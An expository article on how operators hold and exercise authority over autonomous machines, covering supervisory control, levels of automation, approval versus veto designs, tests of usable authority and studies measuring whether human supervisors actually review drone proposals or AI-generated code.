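# Operator authority in interfaces that direct autonomous systems

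## What does it mean for an operator to direct an autonomous machine?

An autonomous machine does at least part of its work without moment-to-moment human control. Examples include a drone that holds its own altitude and a warehouse robot that finds its own way to a shelf. Most such machines still have an operator, the person who directs or supervises the machine while it works. The operator works through an interface, which may be a wall of screens or a single button. One operator may supervise many machines. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of humanoid robots that work in connected groups, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) expect that a single factory may run hundreds of these robots, with a human supervisor who approves exceptions.

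"Directing" a machine can mean having authority over it, exercising that authority, or influencing what the machine does. Authority is the right to direct the machine in a given decision, and a rule, an organisation or the machine's own design can grant it. An operator exercises authority by deciding to direct the machine, or by considering the case and deciding to let the machine proceed. Influence is the difference the operator's choices make to what the machine does. A person who steers by hand normally does all three at once, but when a computer takes over the steering, an operator can more easily do one without the others.

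### From steering to supervising

Someone who steers by hand is part of the control loop. The pilot of a remote-controlled submersible sees it drift left, pushes the stick right, watches the result and corrects again. If the pilot lets go, the steering stops. Slow signals make this hard. Sound takes about two seconds to travel through water to a vehicle 1,500 metres away and back, so a pilot using an acoustic link is always correcting an error that is out of date. One remedy is to have a computer on the vehicle make the fast corrections while the person chooses where to go and what to do there.

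Undersea work was an early application of this idea. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan built a computer-controlled manipulator named SUPERMAN, in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine performed the well-defined subtasks.

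In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors the machine and intervenes when needed. Under the stricter definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. It does this by sensing the surroundings, comparing them with the goal and correcting the difference, with no person in between.

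The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with office life. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The analogy also applies to authority. Under the strict definition, Sheridan and Hennessy write, the computer can act on new information with "only blanket authorization" from its supervisor. One instruction at the start of a shift may therefore cover hundreds of later actions that the supervisor never considers individually. The supervisor cannot follow every event in the system, and may be unable to weigh every relevant factor even with all the information available.

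Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's job into five steps:

1. Plan, which includes setting subgoals.
2. Instruct the computer.
3. Monitor what it does and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene, which means breaking into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
5. Learn from the experience, so as to plan better.

The steps run at different speeds. The operator alternates quickly between monitoring and adjusting, takes longer to return from intervening to instructing, and uses the lessons of experience in the next plan only after a long delay. The work therefore depends more on judgement than on manual skill.

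Many researchers now prefer the term human-machine teaming. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from human-machine interaction, in which a person and a machine communicate through an interface and the person can act as the decision-maker. In teaming, the two are partners with a shared objective. The related term human-autonomy teaming adds that the partners depend on each other and have distinct roles, and that the machine can deal with other team members independently.

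Under supervisory control, a machine receives goals and reports results. A machine that works as a teammate may also propose a plan, ask for help or hand a decision over to the person. Directability is the extent to which one team member can change what another is doing, and in a team the machine may be able to redirect the person too. None of these definitions establishes who has the final say. A person and a machine with the same objective can still choose conflicting actions, so they need a rule for whose choice takes priority.

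### Three things that can come apart

Sheridan and Hennessy give a very simple example of supervisory control. A lift operator sees a passenger about to enter and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. The operator has the right to hold the doors, decides to hold them, and changes what the doors do, but small changes to the example would leave only one of these true.

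Suppose the operator has the right to control the doors and a working button for doing so, but is reading a newspaper. The operator then has only authority, because the doors close on schedule as they would with nobody aboard.

Suppose instead that the building's manager moved control of the doors to a central desk overnight and told nobody. The operator sees the passenger, decides to hold the doors and presses a dead button. This is exercise without the right and without the effect. (Strictly, nobody can exercise a right that has lapsed. What remains is the decision, and the decision is what researchers look for when they study exercise.)

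Suppose an off-duty lift operator stops in the doorway to tie a shoelace. A sensor detects the obstruction and the doors reopen. The operator's choice of where to stop influenced the lift, but the operator had no right to control the doors at that moment and was not trying to direct them.

Public offices that use automated decisions face less clear-cut versions of the same problem. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a guide to what goes wrong when organisations rely on a human supervisor, describes several. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override a classification, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. When England's exams regulator used an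 algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The case of the police in Durham, in north-east England, is harder to interpret. Officers there made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the recommendation of a risk-scoring tool. Their frequent agreement could mean that they deferred to the tool, which was the worry, or that they thought about each suspect and found the recommendation sound. The arrangement clearly gave them authority, but the rate of agreement alone cannot establish whether they exercised it.

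### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of how much of a job the computer does began in Sheridan and Verplank's report on undersea teleoperators and has ten levels. At level 1 the person decides and does everything without the computer's help. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

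One number for a whole machine hides a good deal. A car's navigation software gathers position and traffic data with no help from the driver, works out the delays and suggests a route. It does not turn the wheel. Is that a high level or a low one? Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with the difficulty by dividing the work into four stages:

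- acquiring information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

Each stage can have its own level of automation. The navigation software is highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, sits at about level 4 in choosing a route, and leaves the driver to carry out the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A driver who no longer plans routes now has to notice when the suggested route is bad.

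An operator may have authority in one stage but not in another. Someone who makes the final decision on every action may have no control over which facts the machine collected or how it ranked them, and so must choose from options that earlier stages have already narrowed.

Both schemes describe a system's design but not what the person at the console does with it. Two control rooms can run identical software at level 6 even if an operator studies every case in one and nobody is at the console in the other.

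### In, on and out of the loop

Military and legal writers more often describe the operator's position in terms of "the loop", meaning the cycle in which a system decides and acts. Many quote the definitions in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

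Official American terms are roughly similar. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which includes a class of "operator-supervised" weapons. These select and engage targets without further input but allow an operator to override them. The directive classes them as autonomous weapons despite the override.

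Whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on what the loop includes. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, illustrates this problem with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the management of speed and distance. The same problem arises with pilots who will direct uncrewed "wingmen" by play calling, which means ordering a prepared routine and leaving the details to the aircraft. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, though these pilots could also be described as on it. DiNapoli adds that the phrase "in the loop" sets no standard for how much the person must contribute, and wants the Defense Department to stop evaluating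 AI in these terms.

The hardware doesn't determine whether an operator is in or on the loop, either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed with an "operator on the loop". The drone can complete a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

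Interfaces are often easier to compare by what the machine does when the operator gives no answer. In an approval design the machine waits until the operator says yes, while in a veto design it proceeds unless the operator says no. These designs correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale, and some automation researchers call them management by consent and management by exception. An approval design puts the operator in the loop for that decision, and a veto design puts the operator on the loop. The terms "approval" and "veto" have the advantage that anyone can check which one applies by leaving the console alone and seeing whether the machine proceeds.

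### Four search drones

In an invented example, one operator supervises four drones searching hill country for a missing person. The drones survey 1,000 map cells from high altitude, and their software proposes a low pass over 200 of them for a closer look. Each proposal appears on the operator's screen, and the pass starts after ten seconds unless the operator cancels it.

This is a veto design. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the drones acquire the images, analyse them and fly the passes automatically, and the operator can intervene only at the choice of action, where the system works at level 6. The operator can cancel only the 200 proposals, because the drones plan no low pass over the other 800 cells. Each proposal can be cancelled for ten seconds. If the proposals arrive one at a time, each as the last one's ten seconds run out, they need a little over 33 minutes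 of unbroken attention. If all four drones make a proposal at the same moment, the operator has two and a half seconds for each.

An approval version could use the same drones and nearly the same screen, but each drone would wait for the operator's approval. The two versions differ most when the operator is busy. If the operator turns away to take a radio call, the drones in the veto version keep flying passes, while those in the approval version wait.

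Suppose the log of the veto version shows 200 low passes and no cancellations. At least three different situations could produce this log. The head of the rescue team may have reserved all decisions about passes and had the operator there only to watch, in which case the operator had no authority. The operator may have had the right to cancel and a working button, but spent the whole flight on the radio. Or the operator may have examined all 200 proposals and agreed with every one.

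A log with 30 cancellations would be more informative, since somebody evidently pressed the button, but it would not be enough to tell whether the operator influenced where the drones flew. If the software proposed the same 30 cells again a few minutes later, and the drones flew them while the operator was busy elsewhere, the cancellations delayed the passes without changing which cells the drones covered.

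Answering the three questions requires different information. Whether the operator had authority depends on the rules of the operation and the commands that the system obeys. Whether the operator exercised it depends on what they looked at and decided, including any decisions not to intervene in a pass. Establishing influence requires comparing what the drones did with what they would have done had the operator chosen differently. The remedies also differ. A new rule that gave the operator the right to cancel would help the one who was there only to watch, but not the one on the radio.

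## How can one tell whether an operator holds authority?

An operator rarely has authority over everything a machine does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on how people take part in automated decisions, gives the example of a self-driving vehicle. It changes lanes only when the person aboard confirms. It picks its own route around traffic, but the person can override the choice. In an emergency it brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to step in. The person therefore has a different kind of authority over lanes, routes and braking. They may also be able to adjust how readily the emergency braking triggers, which gives them some say in when the vehicle will stop, even though they can't intervene in any particular stop.

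Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, divide authority more finely still. They split each drone task into four stages (observe, orient, decide and act) and give each stage one or more operating modes. The final stage of a landing might have three modes: the operator flies the drone down by hand, the drone lands and the operator cannot intervene, or the drone lands unless the operator disconnects the autopilot. They treat the choice between modes as a second level of authority, so an operator who can veto a landing in one mode may not have the right to select that mode.

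### Nine powers

The word "control" can refer to any of at least nine powers:

- setting a goal, such as which valley to search
- assigning a task, such as sending one drone to the northern ridge
- choosing the method, such as the route and height of a flight
- approving an action, as in an approval design
- vetoing an action, as in a veto design
- interrupting an action already under way
- overriding the machine, which means replacing its action with the operator's own, often by steering by hand
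- changing the limits within which the machine makes its own choices
- shutting the machine down

An operator can have one kind of authority over a system without having the others. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a study of how officers might direct military robots, favours orders in which the officer sets the objective and the constraints but deliberately leaves the method open. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for software that governs robots, makes the operator's powers a setting with five options: approving every action, approving only risky ones, being able to interrupt the robot, being able to take direct control, or only reviewing what the robot did. Reviewing an action afterwards gives the operator no authority over it, although the review may lead to changes in later actions.

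Approving and vetoing are adjacent on the ten-level scale of automation, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind. They compare approval to a gate, because nothing gets through until a person opens it, and a veto to a switch, because the process runs by default and a person can redirect it.

Directing a machine by changing its limits is different from designing it, though the two are easy to confuse. Baum and Laux set three conditions for counting the power to change limits as human involvement in a running system. The system must already be in service, the change must suit a particular setting, and the person must be able to revise it after seeing the results. A supervisor who raises a drone's minimum height for today's search because of power lines, and can lower it again tomorrow, is directing the drone, whereas an engineer who permanently fixes that height at the factory is designing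 it.

### A three-part test

Whether an operator has one of these powers depends on three things:

1. Do the rules permit the operator to use it?
2. Does the interface include a command for it?
3. Does the machine obey the command in time?

An operator has usable authority over a decision if the rules permit the operator to make it, the interface provides a command for it, and the command works in time. If the rules permit the decision but the command is missing, fails or takes effect too late, the authority is only nominal. If the rules do not permit the decision, the operator has no authority over it, even if the interface allows the operator to carry it out.

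The first place to look is in laws, orders and job descriptions, but these may conflict, as they did in the Polish job centres where some managers forbade overrides. Permission can also lapse. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a study of American rules for weapons and vehicles, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) found that the Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons let officials waive the requirement for last-resort human intervention in cases of "urgent military operational need", which the directive did not define.

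One has to inspect the interface to answer the second question. Some rules require a command without specifying its purpose. Firlej and Taeihagh report that Illinois, Connecticut and Washington, D.C. required self-driving cars to have a manual override and a driver ready to use it, but did not specify which driving tasks the driver had to perform, or when.

Finding the third answer requires a trial or an accident. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots kept trying to regain control. The pilots had the right to fly the aircraft and the controls to do so, but the aircraft did not do what they commanded.

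A working command can also arrive too late. Suppose a drone will start a low pass ten seconds after proposing it. The proposal takes one second to reach the screen, the operator needs four seconds to read it and one to press "cancel", and the signal takes one second to return. The cancellation arrives after seven seconds, three seconds before the pass would start. If the team moves to a slower link that adds two seconds in each direction, the cancellation arrives after eleven seconds, when the pass has already begun. The operator still has the same button and the same formal right to cancel, but can no longer stop the pass from starting.

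Firlej and Taeihagh describe a similar problem with an imaginary "Weapon B", which chooses its own targets and gives a person a very short time to veto each attack. They argue that whether the weapon is under human control depends on when a person can actually use the veto, and that this is more than a technical matter. The time needed depends on what the person has to check. One second may be enough to press a button, but it is too little to find out whether a vehicle is an ambulance.

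Other researchers include more conditions in their tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires human control to be "effective rather than nominal", and warns that an emergency button offers little protection if the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates a person's capacity to intervene from whether an intervention is available and workable in the situation. That capacity includes permission, skill, an understanding of the situation and willingness to act. Sterz and colleagues, quoted in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), hold that oversight is effective only if the person has causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

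Usable authority is closest to causal power, the first of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. It does not require willingness, because an operator who does not bother to press a working button still has authority and has failed to use it. Leaving out information is harder to justify. An operator whose camera feed has died can still cancel a drone's pass, but has no basis for choosing which passes to cancel. The three-part test would count this veto as usable, so it sets only a minimum for effective oversight.

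### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) draw on their work with highly automated cars to relate authority to three other concepts. They apply all four to machines as well as people, though they assign the machine's share of responsibility to the people and organisations behind it.

- Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action or carry it out. It includes resources such as time and tools.
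- Authority is what a person or machine may do. The designer usually grants it in advance.
- Control is influencing a situation so that it develops, or stays, as the controller prefers.
- Responsibility is a duty that someone assigns beforehand and for which others hold the person to account afterwards.

Ability makes control possible, authority permits it, and responsibility may motivate it. A person who has all three must still act to exercise control.

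Flemisch and colleagues want the four to be consistent. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Each term here refers to a share of the whole task. Whoever has more of the control should also bear more of the responsibility. It would be an extreme violation if a machine did the entire task while the human kept all the responsibility. Nominal authority violates the second half of the rule, since the operator is permitted to do something they have no means of doing.

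Their diagram shows all four concepts on one horizontal scale, which runs from fully manual to fully automated control. Bars above the scale belong to the human and bars below it to the machine. One pair of bars shows which divisions of the work each can handle. If the machine needs a person to do at least 20% of the work, for example, its bar stops short of the automated end. Shorter bars mark the divisions that the designers allow, with a solid border around the current one and dashed borders around the alternatives. Vertical lines show who is actually in control, and the letter R marks how the two sides divide responsibility.

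Arrows on the diagram show who may change the division. A solid arrow means that the human or machine can make the change, and a dashed arrow means that it can only propose one. Flemisch and colleagues call the authority to change the division "control change authority", which corresponds to the second level of authority in Saget and colleagues' scheme. The human and machine often have unequal shares of it. In the model from *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the human can take over unilaterally, but both must agree before the human hands authority to the machine.

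A European research project called HAVEit put these ideas into test cars. In normal driving, the car could suggest a switch between the three levels of automation, but only the driver could make it. In an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, the car could take full control. The driver still had the right to take control back, though no longer able to handle the situation. Flemisch and colleagues knowingly accepted this inconsistency because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to be able at all times to control the vehicle "or to guide his animals". The chapter *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) quotes this wording and describes it as a loophole for kinds of control less direct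 than a steering wheel.

The diagram also uses a letter C to mark the control that people believe or intend someone to have, which may be in a different place from the lines for actual control. For example, a driver may press a button and assume that control has shifted when the car was unable to accept the change. HAVEit guarded against this during handovers to the driver. The car gave up control only after a clear sign that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel, pressure on a pedal or a button press for a lower level of automation. If the driver did not respond in time, the car brought itself to a safe stop.

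### Two ways to classify control

Firlej and Taeihagh classify the kinds of human control that American regulators ask for, whereas Flemisch and colleagues' diagram describes one machine at one moment. Direct control happens while the system operates. A person may control it continuously or be able to override it, and may do either remotely. California, for example, allowed cars without a driver aboard if a remote operator could monitor them and take over. Indirect control happens through design, including testing that makes the system reliable and predictable, and ethical rules that the system follows when an accident is unavoidable.

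Only direct control gives the operator any of the nine powers while the machine works. Engineers, testers and regulators exercise indirect control, so a system could be under "human control" even if the person at the console had no authority. Firlej and Taeihagh found that American policy was moving in this direction for cars, with states treating a human driver mainly as a temporary safety backup. The typology also defines control "in the loop" as constant physical control, which does not cover an operator who approves actions one at a time and otherwise leaves the machine alone.

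In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements, which are written statements of what a system must do, from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. They sorted the requirements into 21 groups and gave each group one or more of the labels human-led, robot-led and shared. Configuring a robot and authorising a restart after an emergency stop are human-led, while reporting the robot's status is robot-led. Dealing with a failure has all three labels because the robot detects the fault and puts itself in a safe state, a person usually chooses the response, and both carry it out.

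Mavridou and colleagues also separate fixed limits on authority from authority that people and robots allocate during operation. One NASA requirement includes both, because it lets the operator change a robot's configuration but only within the system's safety and performance limits. Since the operator's choice can change from minute to minute, an investigator establishing who had authority at 14:05 needs the fixed rules and a record of every change before that time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording who or what was in control, when this changed, what information supported the change and whether the recipient took over.

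The label "shared" is less helpful for telling who has authority. Mavridou and colleagues match it to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, so it covers both approval and veto designs, though only an approval design makes the machine wait for the operator. Experts they interviewed also questioned the assumption that control flows mainly from human to robot, and described cases where a robot must guide a person or temporarily take precedence.

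When Mavridou and colleagues tested their scheme on 448 further requirements from 19 sources, only four concerned overriding or shutting down a robot, three concerned starting or restarting it, and one concerned recovery from failure. They regard this as a real gap in how engineers specify such systems. The count could understate the operator's authority, since a single sentence allowing the operator to override the robot at any time would cover every action, and requirements for switching between manual and automatic operation belong to another group. Still, four requirements can come from at most four sources, so at least 15 sources have nothing in the override group. Even a clear requirement shows only what a system is supposed to do, and finding out whether the robot stops takes a trial.

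### Who could make the action happen?

A three-part test of one operator can miss other people with access to the machine. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, begin with the action and work back to everyone who could cause it. All three work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, a company whose own product is one of the paper's cases, but the method doesn't depend on that case. It has five main steps:

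1. Name one specific action.
2. List every route to it, including maintenance, software updates and the recovery of lost passwords.
3. For each route, list the parties whose decisions it needs.
4. Count parties under common control as one.
5. Discard any set of parties that contains a smaller set able to cause the action by itself.

The sets that remain are the smallest sufficient sets. A group X is sufficient, meaning it can cause the action, if Req(w) ⊆ X for at least one workable route w, where Req(w) is the set of parties that w needs. A sufficient set is "smallest" if removing any one member would make it insufficient, so an action may have several smallest sets of different sizes.

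Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a device that produces digital signatures. Party C sends commands, party B runs both the checkpoint that accepts or refuses them and the component that signs, and party A controls updates and maintenance. The normal route needs both B and C. But A can install maintenance software and produce the same signature without either of them, so the smallest sets of parties that can produce a signature are {B, C} and {A}. B can refuse every request from C but still cannot stop A from producing the signature. Wu and colleagues conclude that a veto applies only to the routes that pass through it.

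The fourth step matters when an organisation relies on several approvers. For example, a rule may require two of three managers to agree. An administrator who can reset all three managers' passwords and approve in their names can satisfy that rule alone, so it does not guarantee two independent decisions.

The method can fail to distinguish an approval from a working veto. It counts a party's decision not to refuse as a contribution, so both can produce the same smallest sets. Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch is still needed to tell them apart. The results also depend on a complete list of routes, so an analyst who overlooks a maintenance port may name the wrong parties.

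Wu and colleagues define authority as a power to change which outcomes are possible, whether or not anyone has a right to it. A thief who seizes the command channel has authority under this causal definition. Flemisch and colleagues base authority on permission, so under their definition the thief has ability and perhaps control but no authority. An operator with a legal right to stop a machine but a stop button that doesn't work has authority under the permission-based definition and none under the causal one.

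A security team that wants to know who could launch a drone needs the causal definition, because a thief could launch it without permission. Investigators of a failed rescue need the permission-based definition, because without it they could not conclude that an organisation had given its operator a right but no means of using it. To have usable authority, an operator needs both the right to give a command and a command that works.

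### The search drones again

In the veto version of the drone search, the operator has ten seconds to cancel a pass. Suppose the team has the following rules and equipment.

| Power | Do the rules permit it? | Is there a command? | Do the drones obey in time? | Operator's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the search area | No, the search leader does this | No | – | None |
| Assign drones to areas | Yes | No, the software does this | – | Nominal |
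| Choose the height of a pass | Yes | Yes, a slider | No, they read it only at take-off | Nominal |
| Approve a pass | No | No | – | None |
| Veto a pass | Yes | Yes, "cancel" | Yes for one proposal, not for four at once | Usable for one at a time |
| Interrupt a pass | Yes | Yes, "hover" | Yes | Usable |
| Override by flying by hand | Yes | Yes, a joystick | Not behind the ridge, where the signal fails | Usable in front of the ridge, nominal behind it |
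| Change the minimum height | No, a technician does this | Yes, an unlocked menu | Yes | None |
| Shut down | Yes | Yes, "land all" | Yes | Usable |

Whether the operator can use the veto depends on how many proposals arrive together. With the faster link, the operator needs five seconds to read and cancel each proposal, and the signal takes one second each way. If four arrive together, the first cancellation reaches its drone after seven seconds and the second after twelve, which is two seconds too late. The operator can stop any one of the four passes but doesn't have time to read and stop them all.

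The smallest sufficient sets also change. When the operator has time to cancel a pass, the set consists of the operator and whoever controls the planning software. For the three passes that the operator cannot cancel in time, whoever controls the software is sufficient alone. If the technician can also load a flight plan directly into a drone, and the operator's commands cannot stop that flight, the technician is sufficient alone for every pass.

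The operator has no right to change the minimum height but could do so through the unlocked menu. The operator has the right to fly the drones by hand behind the ridge but cannot do so. The team could lock the menu and put a radio relay on the ridge.

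## How can one tell whether the operator exercises it?

An operator who directs the machine usually leaves a trace, such as a cancelled pass or a new route. An operator who considers the machine's action and lets it proceed also exercises authority, but may leave no trace. An operator who did nothing may have judged the action sound, missed it, or still been reading when time ran out, and the machine's log can look the same in all three cases.

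In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company. The pilots supervised simulated deliveries in two hour-long sessions, with an average of about 30 drones in the air in one and 76 in the other, and they could pause the whole fleet. During part of each session, crewed aircraft came near, but the researchers had designed these encounters not to need a pause. Later the weather report changed to high winds or low cloud, and the pilots were supposed to pause. Doing nothing was therefore the correct response to the encounters but a mistake after the report changed. A few pilots had still not paused more than five minutes after the new report appeared, probably because they had not noticed it.

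The pilots also answered questions as they worked, including whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. In the weather task, Adams and colleagues marked "no" as correct only if the pilot had already paused the fleet.

An operator who runs out of time to review a proposal may have had no usable authority to exercise. For example, if four search drones propose passes at the same time and the operator is still reading the second proposal when its pass starts, the operator has not neglected it.

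### Signs that an operator considered a case

If the interface lists proposals by title, opening one is the simplest sign that the operator considered it. But people open things out of habit, and an operator who can see every detail on the main screen doesn't need to open any. A click in an approval design may be as weak a sign as silence in a veto design. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging it does not become an overseer, even though the system cannot proceed without the click. Someone who monitors a veto design attentively may provide better oversight.

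Response time is most useful when it is very short. If a proposal takes four seconds to read, an operator who approves it after one second cannot have read it. A long delay is weaker evidence, because the operator may have spent it on the radio.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested time and several other signs in an experiment with software rather than robots. Thirty-six people each used an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the researchers knew about but the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 usable attempts. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on those attempts, including the time to make the repair, and 5.8 minutes on the others. They went without typing for 62% of the time in successful attempts and 43% in failed ones, so an operator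 who looks idle may be thinking. Typing speed did not predict the result.

Eye trackers can show whether an operator looked at the right part of the screen. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) built a warning system that used eye tracking and tested it with 25 participants, mostly students in military training, who used three drones to protect a simulated convoy. The system displayed a warning if a participant did not look at an important change within three seconds. Someone who doesn't look at a change has probably missed it, but a long look is poor evidence of good judgement. Without the warnings, participants watched the convoy's health bar for longer (a median of about 19 seconds, compared with 13 with them) but performed worse overall. Jei and colleagues suggest that participants watched the bar more because the convoy was taking more damage.

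Eye movements were no easier to interpret in the coding experiment. Across all participants, successful attempts had fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) per minute than failed ones. But the 16 people who found one hidden fault and missed the other averaged about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. Combining gaze with other behaviour may help. Nguyen and colleagues cite a simulated task with two robots in which such a combination classified the operator's awareness as high or low with 74% accuracy.

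Questions and tests can be stronger signs, because an operator who asks for a second camera angle is probably thinking about the pass. How much they reveal depends on what the operator asks. In one programming task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in all 71 attempts:

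- In 65, they did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic test.
- In 40, they checked a risk specific to the task. In most of the others they did something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the fault.
- In 30, they recognised the fault from that evidence, and in 26 of these they fixed it. They fixed two more faults by other means.

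In five attempts, participants misread the evidence in front of them. Whether they exercised authority depends on whether exercising it requires a correct decision. Dissanayake and colleagues avoid this problem by separately measuring how careful people believe they were, what checking they visibly did, and whether they dealt with the fault. Of these, visible checking is closest to exercising authority. A person who considers a case and gets it wrong has still made a decision, and needs different help from a person who never looked.

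The remaining option is to ask operators afterwards, but operators under investigation have a reason to say that they looked, and memory is unreliable. In the convoy experiment, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the warnings. They may have forgotten them, responded to them without being aware of it, or never seen them. Operators' confidence is no more reliable than their memory. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left a hidden fault unfixed, the programmers rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who found one fault and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they found.

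Asking operators questions while they work, as Adams and colleagues did, avoids relying on their memory but may change what they do. A pilot asked about changing the system's status may check the weather because of the question.

### Counting decisions in the drone search

Suppose the operator of the four search drones receives 200 proposals for low passes. The operator cancels 20, opens 60 and lets them through, and never looks at the other 120. Two rates describe this:

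intervention rate = cancelled ÷ all proposals = 20 ÷ 200 = 10%

consideration rate = (cancelled + considered and let through) ÷ all proposals = (20 + 60) ÷ 200 = 40%

The intervention rate alone says little about how much the operator considered. Two other operators could have the same rate after working very differently.

| Operator | Cancelled | Considered and let through | Never considered | Intervention rate | Consideration rate |
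|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at some proposals | 20 | 60 | 120 | 10% | 40% |
| Looks only at those they cancel | 20 | 0 | 180 | 10% | 10% |
| Looks at everything | 20 | 180 | 0 | 10% | 100% |

The 40% figure is correct only if the operator considered every proposal they opened. Suppose 15 of the 60 were open for less than four seconds, the time it takes to read one. Excluding those 15 leaves 65 considered proposals and lowers the rate to 32.5%. A team that publishes a consideration rate therefore needs to publish its rule for what counts as considered.

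The rate also depends on which proposals are counted. Suppose 40 of the 120 unseen proposals expired while the operator was reading others. Leaving them out raises the rate from 40% (80 of 200) to 50% (80 of 160). Someone worried about unchecked flights needs the 40% rate, because it measures how much of the drones' activity received human consideration. Someone assessing the operator needs the 50% rate, because it measures how far the operator used the opportunities available.

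A low consideration rate may also be deliberate. Several programmers interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less when little was at stake. The drone operator might likewise decide before take-off to ignore passes over open grass and concentrate on those near power lines. The rate stays at 40% because the operator made one decision about a whole class of passes without considering each of them. But it would be wrong to describe all the unseen passes as neglect.

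### When operators step in

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied when people with different levels of experience choose to help a robot. They recruited 27 staff and students from two Australian research institutions and classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced. Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to travel to.

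The robot's movements were prerecorded, so all participants saw the same events until they intervened. In each tunnel the researchers planned a failure, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage. They measured each intervention against a baseline, the moment the robot had been stuck there for ten seconds. The simulation stopped when the participant placed the waypoint, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

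Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, and their timing varied less. They tended to react to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. The other two groups waited until nearer the planned failure. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall because it sometimes freed itself in that time. An experienced participant who intervened thought afterwards that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

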